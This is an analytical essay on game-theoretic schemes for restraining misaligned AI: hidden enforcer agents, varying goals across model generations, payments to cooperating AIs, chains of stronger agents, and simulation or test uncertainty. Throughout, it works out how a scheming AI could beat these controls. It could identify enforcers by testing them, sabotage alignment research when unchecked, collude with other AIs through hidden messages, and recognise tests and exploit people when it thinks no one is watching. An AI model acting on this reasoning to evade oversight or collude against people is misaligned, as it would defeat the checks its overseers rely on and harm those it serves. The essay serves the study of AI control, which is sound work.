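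Training might also accidentally produce agents that punish other AIs for siding with people. If such an agent imposed the same loss of 10 and there were one watcher, the share of enforcers would have to exceed the share of these agents by 20 percentage points. Developers would need to know about both groups to predict how a self-interested AI would behave.

### When an AI can test the others

Deterrence depends on the AI not knowing who the enforcers are. Suppose 20% of agents are enforcers and the AI has a test that identifies an agent's type correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 agents, 200 are enforcers, and the test wrongly labels 20 of them as non-enforcers. It correctly labels 720 of the other 800 as non-enforcers. An agent labelled a non-enforcer therefore has a 20 in 740 chance of being an enforcer, about 2.7%. Exploiting a person in front of that agent carries an expected loss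 of 0.27, well below the gain of 2.

The AI would still behave well in front of the 26% of agents that the test flags. It would exploit people in front of the other 74% and make an average profit of about 1.28 per encounter, after subtracting the occasional penalty. Developers would need many more enforcers to restore full deterrence.

| Agents watching | Share of enforcers needed without a test | Share needed if the AI tests each program once |
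|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 69% |
| Five copies of one program | 20% | 69% |
| Five agents running three different programs | 7.2% | 41% |
| Five agents with separately drawn dispositions | 4.4% | 29% |

Copies are also easier to test, because the AI can question one copy and apply the answer to the rest. If two tests with independent errors both cleared the same program, the 20% suspicion would fall to about 0.3%.

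A real test might involve asking agents hypothetical questions, studying their past behaviour or reading what their developers have published. Enforcers also reveal themselves whenever they punish someone. Self-interested agents could make enforcers harder to identify by sometimes punishing too, as the self-interested person imitates a grim-trigger player in the finite game, but they would need an incentive to do so.

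Developers could try to hide the disposition until an enforcer witnesses an offence. But safety testers look for this kind of hidden behaviour, because a dangerous model might also act normally until the right moment. Developers would know which systems they had trained as enforcers, but would find it hard to check that the training had worked without a test that other AIs might also learn to use.

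Falsely announcing that enforcers exist could deter an AI, since deterrence depends only on what the AI believes, but the bluff would fail once an AI harmed someone in front of many witnesses and nothing happened. It could also damage trust in other human promises. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 post by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, lists attempts to teach AIs false facts among the practices that could make human offers less credible.

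### Different goals for each generation

Developers could also use randomness to affect what AI systems want. An AI that is too weak to take over might still help a later one do so. Redwood Research's post describes a hypothetical model in March 2028 that wants to seize power but knows it can't. It does most of its work properly but sabotages alignment research when nobody can easily check. Nobody finds out it is misaligned, and that December the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually takes over.

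The early model has a reason to do this only if it expects a successor to further its goals. An unsigned proposal that the post cites, *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, suggests making the two unlikely to share goals. Developers would change the random seeds, the architecture or the order of the training data, any of which might affect the goals a model forms early in training. They would still try to give every generation human goals in the end, but if they failed, each generation would at least be misaligned in a different way.

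The proposal combines this with a promise of payment. If humans remain in control, they will later examine what each AI did and generously reward those that cooperated. Under its model, the AI cooperates if

*C* × *h* > (*T* − *C*) × *d*

Here *C* is the value of the payment to the AI, and *h* is the chance that humans stay in control even if the AI sabotages them. *T* is the value to the AI of a takeover by other AIs, and *d* is how much the AI's sabotage would raise the chance of such a takeover.

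For example, suppose *h* is 0.6, *d* is 0.1 and the payment is worth 10. A takeover by an AI with the same goals would be worth 100, and a takeover by any other AI would be worth nothing. If the AI is sure its successor will share its goals, the left side is 6 and the right side is 9, so it chooses sabotage. If it thinks the chance of shared goals is only 50%, *T* falls to 50 and the right side to 4, so it cooperates. It switches from cooperation to sabotage when that chance rises above 70%.

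Without a payment or other benefit from human victory, the left side is zero, and sabotage remains worthwhile if there is any chance that the successor shares the AI's goals. Varying the goals weakens the AI's reason to betray people without giving it a reason to help them.

It is unclear whether developers can vary goals this way. Suggestions in the discussion under *Making deals with early schemers* included regenerating all the data used to shape a model's persona, or using a different training method, perhaps from another company. Developers could also change the order of training, for instance by giving one generation mathematics before fiction and reversing the order for the next. Random shuffling alone might produce the same average mixture, and so the same goals, every time.

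Larger changes are expensive, and one commenter thought they might increase overall risk by forcing developers to use methods they hadn't yet adapted to. As a cheaper option, the commenter suggested training a few unusual models only for research. Developers could offer these models deals in return for evidence of misalignment, without deploying them.

An AI might also expect its successor to share its goals despite the changes, because its own existence is evidence that this kind of training can produce them. A commenter gave the example of an AI that wants to harvest all available energy so that it can answer more queries. That goal might easily arise again, because it grows out of the work that developers train every model to do. The commenter contrasted this AI with one that wants chimpanzees to have six fingers on one hand and four on the other, a goal that looks like an accident. The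 proposal acknowledges that the task might determine a model's goals regardless of the training procedure.

Shared goals are less of a concern if AIs are selfish. As Redwood Research points out, an AI that wants pleasant experiences for itself gains nothing from a successor that wants them for *itself*. Two such AIs could have no reason to help each other even if they were trained identically.

Even an AI with unusual goals has other ways to benefit from a successor. It could hope for a reward from the AI that eventually takes over, or try to shape its successor's goals during training. Redwood Research considers both unpromising for early systems. The early AI can't agree terms with a system that doesn't exist yet, and it would have to align its successor in secret when its own developers had failed to align an AI openly. Those obstacles shrink as companies give AI systems more of the work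 of training the next model. The developers' random choices then matter less than the changes the current model can secretly make to the training.

### Would misaligned AIs side with humans?

If training gives AI systems the wrong goals, it may well give different systems different wrong goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would gain no more from a universe full of staples than from one full of people. Misaligned AIs may therefore not be united against humans, who could reward one AI for exposing the others.

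*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers how much harder this would be if the AIs were united. Suppose they all wanted as many resources as possible for the same purpose, and humans offered them half of all future resources. There might be only a 50% chance that humans would keep the promise, and the AIs might halve its value again because they couldn't be sure the evidence for the offer was genuine. Even an offer that large might deter a takeover attempt only if the attempt had about a 10% chance of success or less.

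Suppose that 20 AIs each want resources only for themselves and plan a joint takeover with a 50% chance of success. If they expect to divide everything equally, the attempt is worth 2.5% of all resources to each. Even an AI that valued a human promise at a quarter of its face value would expose the plot if promised just over 10%. Humans would have to reward only one AI, provided that one report was enough to stop the attempt.

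Critics reply that the AIs can make bargains too. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the plan to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest and divide the treasure among themselves.

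The AIs don't need similar goals to make such a bargain. The one that wants paperclips and the one that wants staples would each prefer half the universe to none of it. They would have nothing to gain from a deal only if their goals were directly opposed, and developers don't know how to instil goals that precisely. Similarly, rival European powers met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa. They remained rivals afterwards, and no African ruler had a seat at the conference.

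The AIs' rivalry alone doesn't determine which alliance will form. Suppose two AIs and humanity are competing for resources worth 100, and any two of them can defeat the third. Humans offer the first AI 60. The second AI would otherwise get nothing, so it offers the first 70 and keeps 30. Humans can then offer the first AI 80, or offer the second more than 30. The player left out can always offer one of the others more than it would get under the current division.

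*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* describes such a bidding war and two limits on it. Neither side would offer an AI more than its help was worth, so an AI that could raise humanity's chances by one percentage point could expect at most 1% of the future. And an AI that asked for too much might drive the other two players to make a deal without it. The proposal leaves open where the bidding would end, and humans could win but still give away much of what they were trying to protect.

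Players who can trust each other's promises have an advantage in this contest. When an AI at roughly human level has to choose between people and some unknown future AI, people have the stronger position because they already exist, can negotiate openly, and can leave written evidence of their promises. Redwood Research compares the AI to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the conquering army will reward them, a gamble that has had mixed results.

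People are in a weaker position when several AIs more capable than humans exist at once. According to the proposal, such AIs might communicate secretly, predict one another from knowledge of how they were trained, or make verifiable commitments by changing their own code. Humans can't read or make commitments of that kind, so the AIs might cooperate without them even if none of the AIs were hostile to them. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that current models can exchange hidden messages, even when they were trained separately.

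Two AIs allied against humanity would face their own commitment problem, because whichever grew stronger after winning could take the other's share. If they foresaw this, they might never form the alliance. But they might also solve the problem by jointly building a successor that pursued both sets of goals in agreed proportions. It is hard to be confident that AIs would fail at this if we also expect them to keep complicated agreements with people.

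Developers can make secret alliances harder by limiting communication between systems, erasing their memories between tasks and using models with different origins. But hidden enforcers need almost the opposite conditions, because they can punish only what they see, and a reputation for punishing is useless if nobody remembers it. The connections between AI systems that would let enforcers protect people could also let the systems conspire against people.

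### Why an enforcer would punish

Punishing usually lowers the enforcer's payoff, say by 1. In the finite game, a self-interested player imitates a grim-trigger player to protect its own future payoffs, but an AI that sees another AI exploit a person has lost nothing itself. It would do better to ignore the offence, and a potential offender can predict that.

Humans could offer a bounty for reporting an offence. With a bounty of 2, a watcher would earn a net 1 by reporting, so an offender that gained 2 from the offence could bribe the watcher with slightly more than 1 and keep the rest. A bounty of 3 would make the bribe cost as much as the offence was worth. With five watchers, each able to claim the bounty, a bounty of 1.4 would be enough, because the offender would have to bribe all of them.

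These payments work only if AIs expect humans to pay and expect to do worse by seizing the money. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to care much less about each additional dollar as they get richer, so that small payments are enough. In one example, such an AI would cooperate for an offer of about $394, given a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels and a 51% chance of receiving the payment if it cooperates. But so small an offer is enough only because of the AI's attitude to risk, which developers have to instil, so this approach also depends on training.

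Agents might also punish offences because others would punish them for failing to. If an agent loses 1 by punishing an offence and 10 if it is caught ignoring one, it will punish whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that someone would catch it and enforce the rule. A few committed enforcers could then lead many self-interested agents to enforce the rule too. But the same structure can support almost any rule, including one that requires agents to punish AIs that help people, so something has to make protecting humans the rule they enforce.

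The most direct solution is to train some systems to punish mistreatment of humans even when they gain nothing from it. If they do this because they care about people, the scheme still relies on a trained value, though only a minority of systems need it. They might instead punish out of trained habit, without caring about people, but a capable system might abandon a habit that used resources without serving its goals. Either way, enforcers do worse than systems that leave the punishing to others, so competition could reduce their numbers.

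Training enforcers also shares some of the difficulties of training every system to treat people well. Developers have to specify what counts as mistreatment, and mistakes weaken deterrence. If enforcers always punished the guilty but also punished innocent agents a fifth of the time, good behaviour would protect an AI less, and the required share of enforcers would rise from 20% to 25%.

Some people also object to using punishment at all. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* advises against trying to deter or threaten AIs, and favours agreements that benefit both sides. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post, one commenter called a commitment to punish AIs immoral. Another agreed and added that an AI could reasonably adopt a policy of ignoring threats. If many AIs did so, enforcers would have to carry out burdensome punishments that prevented little harm.

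Refusing to deal with an offender is a milder penalty. Under the standard payoffs, ten rounds of mutual defection instead of cooperation would reduce the offender's payoff by 10. The enforcer would lose 10 too, unless it could find another partner. In a large population it probably could, but so could the offender if other agents didn't join the boycott.

If developers could reliably train AIs to care about people, they could train all of them and would have little need for hidden enforcers. The scheme is most useful when training works only some of the time. If training independently produced a committed enforcer in 30% of systems, the other systems would have reason to behave well even with only one agent watching. That agent would have a 30% chance of being an enforcer, which is above the 20% threshold.

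But if developers use the same method on every system, it may fail in all of them for the same reason. There might then be a 30% chance that every system is an enforcer and a 70% chance that none is. A misaligned AI would know that the method had failed on itself, and could infer that it had failed on the others too and that no enforcers were watching.

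## Treating the weaker well because someone stronger may be watching

Hidden enforcers deter an AI only while other systems are strong enough to hurt it. The most powerful AI in the world would have nobody to fear, unless it thought something more powerful might exist elsewhere or arrive later. Several forum writers argue that if a stronger agent will treat each newcomer the way the newcomer treated those weaker than itself, even a very powerful AI has a selfish reason to be kind to people.

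### The chain of stronger agents

In the argument, civilisation B discovers a weaker one, A, which can't fight back. If B shares, each gets 2. If B takes what it wants, it gets 3 and A gets nothing. Later a stronger civilisation, C, discovers B and faces the same choice, then D discovers C, and so on. If everyone takes, a civilisation in the middle of the chain gets 3 when it is the stronger side and nothing when it is the weaker. If everyone shares, it gets 2 both times.

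The weaker civilisation, A, cannot retaliate against B, so ordinary reciprocity gives B no reason to share. Under the proposed rule, a civilisation stronger than B can retaliate instead. Each civilisation should treat a weaker one at least as well as the weaker one treated those below it, and may take from it if it took from them.

B gives up 1 now by sharing. If C, a stronger agent, later discovers B and knows what B did, B gets 2 that it would otherwise lose. Sharing is worthwhile when the chance of meeting C, multiplied by the chance that C knows B's record, is at least one half. With a 90% chance of meeting C and a 60% chance that C knows the record, the product is 54% and B shares. If C has only a 50% chance of knowing, the product falls to 45% and B takes.

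This assumes that C follows the rule. If B thinks there is an 80% chance that it does, the 54% falls to 43% and B takes after all. A long delay before the meeting would lower the figure further.

The threshold is one half because the payoffs assume that an AI gives up a lot by being kind. If an AI lost 1 unit by sparing people and would lose 100 in a hostile encounter with something stronger, a combined chance of 1% would be enough. Supporters of the argument rely on this, since an AI with the resources of many stars could keep humanity on a small protected "island" using almost none of them. But an AI that shared for this reason would give people only as much as it thought the stronger agent required.

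### Where the chain breaks

The reasoning that ruled out cooperation in the 1,000-round game also applies to a chain with a known last member. The last agent has nobody above it, so it takes. The agent below it knows this and gains nothing from a good record, so it takes too, and so on down to the weakest. According to *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019), theorists usually escape this result by assuming an infinite or unknown number of rounds.

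Uncertainty about where a chain of AIs ends may not be enough to sustain sharing. Suppose the first AI has a 90% chance of meeting a stronger one, the second has an 80% chance, and the chance keeps falling by ten points because stronger agents are rarer. Every AI knows these figures and can always see the others' records. The sixth AI, with only a 40% chance, takes from everyone instead of sharing. The fifth, with a 50% chance, would be just willing to share if a stronger agent would reward it, but the only agent that could do so is the sixth. So the fifth takes too, and the same reasoning eventually leads the first AI to take, despite its 90% chance of meeting a stronger one.

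One critic similarly argued that an agent that knew it was the strongest in the universe would ignore the rule, and that everyone weaker could work that out. A defender replied that no AI could be sure it was the strongest without first solving the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in a universe about 13.8 billion years old. An older AI might exist somewhere and be hard to detect.

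That reply establishes some doubt, but a little doubt isn't enough to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. In the finite games considered earlier, a 5% chance of facing a grim-trigger player could sustain cooperation because the players could lose the benefits of cooperation in hundreds of future rounds. In the chain, each agent has only one later meeting. A 5% chance that this meeting is with a committed follower of the rule adds 0.1 to the agent's expected payoff, while following the rule itself subtracts 1. To break even, the agent would need to expect ten such meetings, all with agents who knew its record.

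Universal selfishness is also an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by being kind if every stronger agent will take from it anyway. Supporters expect agents to move to the kinder equilibrium, where everyone except perhaps the strongest does better. But an agent will switch only if it already expects enough others to follow the rule. An agent with an 80% chance of meeting a stronger agent that knows its record must believe that at least 62.5% of such agents follow the rule. The strongest agent, whose choice matters most, does better by taking, which gives it 3, than by sharing, which gives it 2.

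### What the stronger agent has to know

The rule also gives agents a reason not to carry out its punishments. Suppose A has exploited someone weaker, and B now has A in its power. The rule allows B to take from A. But if C later judges B only by whether it shared or took, punishing A will count against B. B does better to let A off, and A, foreseeing this, has no reason to be kind. Tit for tat had the same weakness, since the punisher gained by forgiving.

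To repair the rule, C must treat taking from an offender differently from taking from an innocent agent. C then needs to know what both A and B did, and whether A's victim was innocent. That depends in turn on how the victim treated an earlier agent.

Economists have studied this problem in models where each generation gives something to the one before and hopes to receive from the one after. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on what agents know about the past rule out such gifts in any equilibrium where agents don't randomise. An earlier version, *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded* (Bhaskar, 1994), reached this result for agents who see only the gifts of a finite number of predecessors. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*,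 showed that cooperation fails in certain classes of games if newcomers see only recent history.

Randomising can restore cooperation, but only precariously. Suppose each agent has an 80% chance of meeting a stronger one that knows its record. The stronger agent always shares with agents that shared, and shares 37.5% of the time with agents that took. Sharing then raises an agent's expected future payoff by exactly 1, the same amount it gives up by sharing. Every agent is therefore indifferent between sharing and taking, so it is willing to share more often with agents that shared than with agents that took.

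But if each agent has a slight private preference for sharing or for taking, that preference settles its choice, whatever the other agent's record. Records then stop affecting behavior, and the reason to share disappears. Bhaskar proved that only the outcome with no gifts survives small random changes of this sort to the agents' preferences.

A reliable label could replace the full history. Bhaskar suggested that money might serve as such a label, since holding it can be evidence that the holder gave something up. For AI systems on Earth, a trusted registry could record which ones had mistreated someone innocent. It is much harder to see who would run a registry for civilisations that have never met.

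Simple records can work in other settings. In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019), each player carries a number, and two players who meet see only each other's numbers. But both players act in every meeting, and results of this kind depend on cooperation being easier with a partner who also cooperates, whereas in the chain only the stronger side has a choice.

The agent must also be unable to tamper with its record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies players who meet random partners and, after each meeting, can erase the evidence of what they did. Partners see the remaining record, but not how many games a player has played. Pei's example is a restaurant that pays customers to remove bad reviews. He proved that if players live long enough, they almost never cooperate, however patient they are. Cheating can't leave a player worse off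 if it can always keep its present record. Only the prospect of a better record can motivate it to cooperate, and that motive disappears once its record can't improve.

In Pei's model, players with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation if cooperating lowers a player's payoff less when the partner defects. In the equilibrium he constructs, a player cooperates until it has one good entry on its record, then defects against everyone for the rest of its life, while newer players cooperate with it. An AI following the same pattern would protect one group of people, keep the good entry on its record and exploit everybody else. Under the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, so Pei's results rule out any cooperative equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs.

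An AI that killed everyone could presumably destroy most of the evidence as well. In one version of the chain argument, light leaving Earth carries a record of the killings into space, so the AI couldn't hide them by recreating people when a stronger visitor arrived. But an observer 1,000 light years away would see the killings after 1,000 years and need at least another 1,000 to respond. If the AI values each year at 0.999 of the one before, it would give a punishment 2,000 years away about 14% of its full weight.

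### Whether humans belong to the chain

Humans have had power over other animals for thousands of years, and an AI that applied the rule literally would look at how they used it. It would find that humans slaughter animals, so it could take from people and still expect a stronger agent to approve.

The original argument leaves open who counts and how much, so one could reply that animals aren't agents in the required sense. But if people may draw a line between themselves and chickens, AI systems may draw one between themselves and people. A rule that protected only agents above human ability would be as stable as one that protected everybody, since each AI would be judged only for how it treated those above the line.

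The defender of the cosmic version anticipated this, arguing that an AI that accepts a rule excluding some weaker agents must worry that stronger agents will adopt one that excludes it, so the safest rule excludes no one. That is a reason to want a generous rule, but it doesn't show that agents will settle on one, and some limit seems unavoidable. Another participant asked whether humans trade reliably with buffalo or mosquitoes. The defender proposed a general concern for anything that shows signs of agency, which extends the rule to mosquitoes but doesn't explain how a selfish AI would come to adopt it.

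A critic pointed out that alliances take resources to form and maintain, and that some agents would lose more by including humanity than humanity could ever repay. If a civilisation that had made room for weaker allies met one that had seized everything it could reach, it isn't obvious which would win. The critic added that if intelligent life is rare, there is less reason to fear someone stronger, but making room for other intelligent life also takes few resources.

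### Teaching the expectation or leaving the AI to infer it

Versions of the argument differ in where the AI's fear of something stronger comes from. In ozb's proposal, it comes from training among agents of mixed intelligence, where almost any agent can safely assume it will eventually meet a much smarter one. Developers could make both the meetings and the records reliable enough for the arithmetic to work. Weaker agents also have some power of their own in this environment, because securing food takes cooperation and a group of them can defeat a single smarter agent.

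A more detailed design adds agents that nobody can copy, which stand in for humans. A copyable agent that dies can return with its grudges and perhaps a smarter model, but when an uncopyable one dies, every agent loses reward. A critic pointed out that if this penalty is large enough, agents will protect the uncopyable ones because of it, and the rest of the design is unnecessary. If the penalty is small, an agent that expects to escape notice can still gain by killing, and some rogues will always remain.

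Once training ends, people can't gang up on a far more capable AI as easily as the weaker agents could in the game, and a smarter AI may never appear. An AI that can still learn would notice the difference, so the lesson would have to persist as a habit or a value after it stopped being an accurate prediction.

In the cosmic version, nobody has to train the AI to treat the weaker well. Any sufficiently rational agent is supposed to realise that others could be stronger and that an alliance open to weak and strong alike would attract the most members. Through a form of reasoning known as superrationality, it would then obey the alliance's rules before meeting any members. The defender of this version nevertheless considered building in a strong prior belief that stronger agents exist, which would require training.

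A third version is about a superintelligence that already exists and might belong to aliens, time travellers or whoever is simulating our world. If these three possibilities are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one is true is 87.5%. The 50% figure is only an assumption, and at 5% each the total falls to about 14%. Even at 87.5%, with the payoffs of the chain, treating people well is the AI's better choice only if it thinks that such a being, if it exists, is at least 57% likely to know what the AI has done and punish it for harming people.

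In this version, the older intelligence may have gone unnoticed because it interferes only in ways that look like chance, as the Allies in the Second World War used decoded German messages sparingly to avoid revealing that they had broken the code. An AI could never rule this out, but if plans to harm people fail no more often than other plans, it has no reason to think that anyone is interfering.

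### Simulated players with unequal power

The supporter of this third version also wrote a program to test whether cooperation survives when power is unequal. It modifies the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that a player's points are also its power and affect the payoffs it faces. A player whose points fall to zero dies. Anyone who defects first against a player with a clean record becomes a known aggressor.

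The Avenger strategy plays grim trigger and also attacks aggressors who have harmed others. The Opportunist strategy plays tit for tat with stronger players and defects against weaker ones. In a typical run with 150 players, 60 followed strategies that never attack without provocation, and about 15 of those 60 survived to round 200. Fewer than 1% of the others did. In runs that started with 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, an average of about 25 Avengers survived, and no Opportunists did.

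Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlived everyone else. A milder punisher, which played tit for tat but opened by defecting against aggressors, did not prevent this. Mistaken blame made less difference than removing Avengers. When the programmer replaced the public label with alliances and had half of all unprovoked attacks blamed on the victim, Opportunists won slightly more often, but the peaceful alliance still usually prevailed.

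These results favour peaceful strategies, but that doesn't mean weak players were protected. Three quarters of the peaceful players died in the typical run, and the reported figures don't show how the weakest of them fared. The program also makes Avengers punish no matter what they lose by it, so it assumes that the enforcers people would need already exist.

The programmer argues that a would-be conqueror among 150 players has a 1 in 150 chance of being the last survivor, while a peaceful player has a 25% chance of surviving. That comparison fits an agent that doesn't know how strong it will be, but an AI that already knows it is the strongest has much better odds than 1 in 150.

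Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, give a more systematic account of what unequal power does when two players meet repeatedly. They define power as the ability to benefit a partner. The stronger player's cooperation is worth 1 + *α* times the usual benefit *b*, and the weaker player's is worth 1 − *α* times it. Cooperation costs either player *c*. Reciprocal cooperation is stable only if the continuation probability *w* satisfies

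*w* > *c* / ((1 − *α*) × *b*)

In the standard payoffs *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so with equal power the formula gives a threshold of one half, the same as for grim trigger. At an *α* of 0.25 the continuation probability must exceed two thirds, and at 0.4 it must exceed 83%. At 0.5 no continuation probability is high enough, because a person's cooperation is then worth only 1 to the AI, the same amount the AI gives up by cooperating.

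Colnaghi and colleagues also let power change from one interaction to the next and let players adjust their behaviour to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who adjusted rarely outperformed those who ignored power differences. The result was different in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. In this game, a strategy that cooperated with equals and stronger partners but defected against weaker ones won when the chance of another round was low to intermediate. It replaced the strategy of reciprocating with everyone once the power gap was large enough.

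This winning strategy closely resembles Opportunist. Some relations between AI and people could look like the snowdrift game. For example, if both need a power grid and people will repair it regardless, an AI does best by leaving the work to them. In the study, though, each player is equally likely to be strong or weak, so even bullies are sometimes the weaker player. An AI that expected always to be stronger than people would have even less reason to hold back. The chain argument also depends on a third party that might punish the strong, and the model doesn't include one.

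### Doubt about whether the world is real

A stronger agent might also be watching already, because the AI's world could be a simulation or a test. An AI that takes this possibility seriously may behave as it thinks the simulators would want, in case they reward it or switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this restraint "anthropic capture".

The AI in the earlier example could expect 80 from an attack sure to succeed and 60 from lasting peace. Suppose that in a test an attack leads to shutdown, worth 0, while good behaviour is still worth 60. The AI then keeps the peace if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that it is in a test. Unlike the threat of an emergency shutdown, the possibility of being tested can deter an AI that is certain it could defeat the humans it can see.

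Some supporters think the real figure would be far above 25%. They expect anyone able to build a superintelligence to test it many times in simulation before releasing it, so most of the times it seemed to be free would be tests. The same doubt might prevent conspiracies, because another AI proposing a rebellion could be working for the testers. If each of ten partners has an independent 10% chance of being an informer, there is a 65% chance that at least one is.

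The strongest version of this argument is that cooperation is the better choice whether or not the world is real. This rests on the assumption that a real rebellion would lead to ruinous conflict. If that is true, the AI has enough reason to cooperate even when it is certain the world is real. Otherwise, the argument depends on how likely the AI thinks it is that it is being tested.

*Achieving AI alignment through deliberate uncertainty in multiagent systems* proposes creating this doubt through training. Developers would stack AI agents in a hierarchy, where agents on each level could read and edit the minds of those below. Some supervisors would tempt the lower agents to cheat, and others would earn rewards for making them more altruistic or exposing cheaters. No agent would know how many levels there were or whether anyone was above it. A supervisor could even make an agent believe that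 it had escaped and become all-powerful, then punish it for misusing that power.

An AI with this history might really escape and still suspect a trick. The proposer compares this to making the AI religious, and hopes that even an AI that doesn't care about people would set aside a little of its power for them in case someone was watching.

A critic replied that an agent may care only about the real world. If an AI wants real paperclips, nothing it does in a simulation can produce or destroy any, so it can ignore that case and ask only what it should do if the world is real. In the numerical example, it would attack even if it thought the chance of a simulation was 99%, because in the remaining 1% attacking still gets it 80 rather than 60. The proposer answered that people who learned they lived in a simulation would still want the same things, but conceded that an AI could reason as the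 critic described if its training went wrong.

The objection is strongest against simulators with no connection to the AI's goals. But an ordinary safety test has real consequences, because developers use the results to decide whether to release the model. An AI that wants real paperclips has reason to pass, since failing would prevent it from ever making any. If its release is worth 60 to it, the threshold returns to 25%. So a safety test can restrain an AI that would be indifferent to alien simulators, as long as the AI can't tell the test from its real work.

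The AI also wouldn't know what the simulators wanted. They might live under different physical laws and have aims that no human would recognise. The proposer noted that an AI could look at the amount of suffering in the world and conclude that whoever runs it doesn't mind. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that it is in a simulation. If 60% of possible simulators would shut it down for attacking and the others wouldn't care, peace is worth 60 and attacking is worth 56. If another 20% would shut it down for *failing* to attack, the value of peace drops to 54 and the AI attacks. The proposer hoped that training would bias the AI's guess towards simulators who care about humans, but the argument then depends on training to produce that bias.

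More basically, nothing in the scheme picks out humans. The proposer expected a clever AI to read what people have written about ethics and work out what its creators wanted. The critic asked why it would consult those discussions rather than pictures of cats or the barking of dogs. Supervisors can pass a concern for humans down the hierarchy, but somebody has to instill it first. Learning to cooperate with other AIs doesn't instill it either, because those AIs can read one another's code and hurt one another, while people may be unable to read an AI's code or hurt it.

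The proposed method for teaching honesty has a similar gap. Developers would leave loopholes in training tasks and teach the AI to report them. The critic pointed out that this covers only the loopholes developers know about, and an AI might still exploit one that nobody had noticed. The proposer accepted that some cheats would go unnoticed, but hoped that the AI would learn a general habit of asking what a task was for.

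### When models recognise the test

The scheme requires an AI that can't tell a test from reality, and current models sometimes can. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 often recognised its vending business as a simulation. This doesn't show that a model could identify every test. A model may also suspect that real work is a test, and that mistake would make it more careful.

The more tests an AI faces, the better it must be at recognising them before they stop restraining it. Suppose it never mistakes a real opportunity to attack for a test, and attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a test is below 25%. When an opportunity looks real, the AI must still consider that it may be a test it failed to recognise. Unrecognised tests therefore restrain it as long as there is at least one for every three real opportunities.

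| Tests for each real opportunity | Share of tests the AI must recognise before it attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 67% |
| 9 | More than 96% |
| 99 | More than 99.7% |

Running many tests would therefore protect people from an AI that was good but not perfect at recognising tests. The calculation assumes that the AI recognises different tests for different reasons. If every test lacked the same real-world feature because developers couldn't imitate it, the AI could recognise 99 tests as easily as one.

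Even a model that believes it is being tested may not conclude that it should treat people well. In the run where Opus 4.8 fixed prices, it seems to have looked for what the simulation prohibited rather than what would be good for customers. This fits the worry about unknown simulators.

Doubt about whether people are real could also weaken an AI's concern for them. Suppose an AI weighs a person's payoff at 0.6 times its own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means giving up 1 so that the person gains 2. The AI values that gain at 1.2, so it cooperates. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the person is real, it values the gain at 0.6 and defects. The uncertainty that restrains a selfish AI can therefore lead a caring one to exploit people, so developers who deliberately create this uncertainty would need to know which kind of AI they have built.

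## Copies: why similar agents cooperate and whether humans are included

A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, so an AI system may spend much of its time dealing with agents almost identical to itself. Copying reduces the number of independent draws that could produce a hidden enforcer, but it also gives AI systems reasons to cooperate that don't depend on punishment. Copies tend to make the same decision, they may be able to read each other's code, and a type that does well may be copied more. These reasons could make cooperation among AI systems very stable. It is less clear how they would affect people, who are not copies of an AI and can't read its code.

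### Copies decide alike

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) describes inviting twenty people to play a prisoner's dilemma by letter. Each player made one choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. A player would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

Hofstadter thought the players should all cooperate. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of America who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reason alone determines how to play, rational players will also all reach the same answer. They will then earn $57 each if they all cooperate or $19 each if they all defect, and everyone prefers $57. He called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do so.

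Fourteen of the twenty defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Even some of the cooperators had reasons other than their similarity to the other players. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Hofstadter conceded that players who think their choice is independent of everyone else's should defect.

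His argument applies much better to copies of a program than it did to his friends. Two copies that receive the same input and use no randomness must make the same choice. In practice, copies often receive different instructions, and language models usually generate text partly at random, so their choices may differ.

### How close the match has to be

Suppose an AI treats its own choice as evidence of what the other agent will do, and expects the two choices to match with probability *p*. Under the standard payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p*. Defecting yields 1 if the other agent also defects and 3 if it cooperates, so its expected payoff is 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when *p* is 75% or more. At 90%, the AI expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

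More generally, the AI has reason to cooperate only if the other agent is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the AI cooperates than when it defects. A 75% match meets this threshold, because the other agent's chance of cooperating rises from 25% if the AI defects to 75% if it cooperates. The AI has no such reason if the other agent cooperates 95% of the time whatever the AI does, because the AI then expects 1.9 from cooperating and 2.9 from defecting.

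This reasoning fails under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. The AI's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so by this theory defection is still the dominant strategy and the AI should defect.

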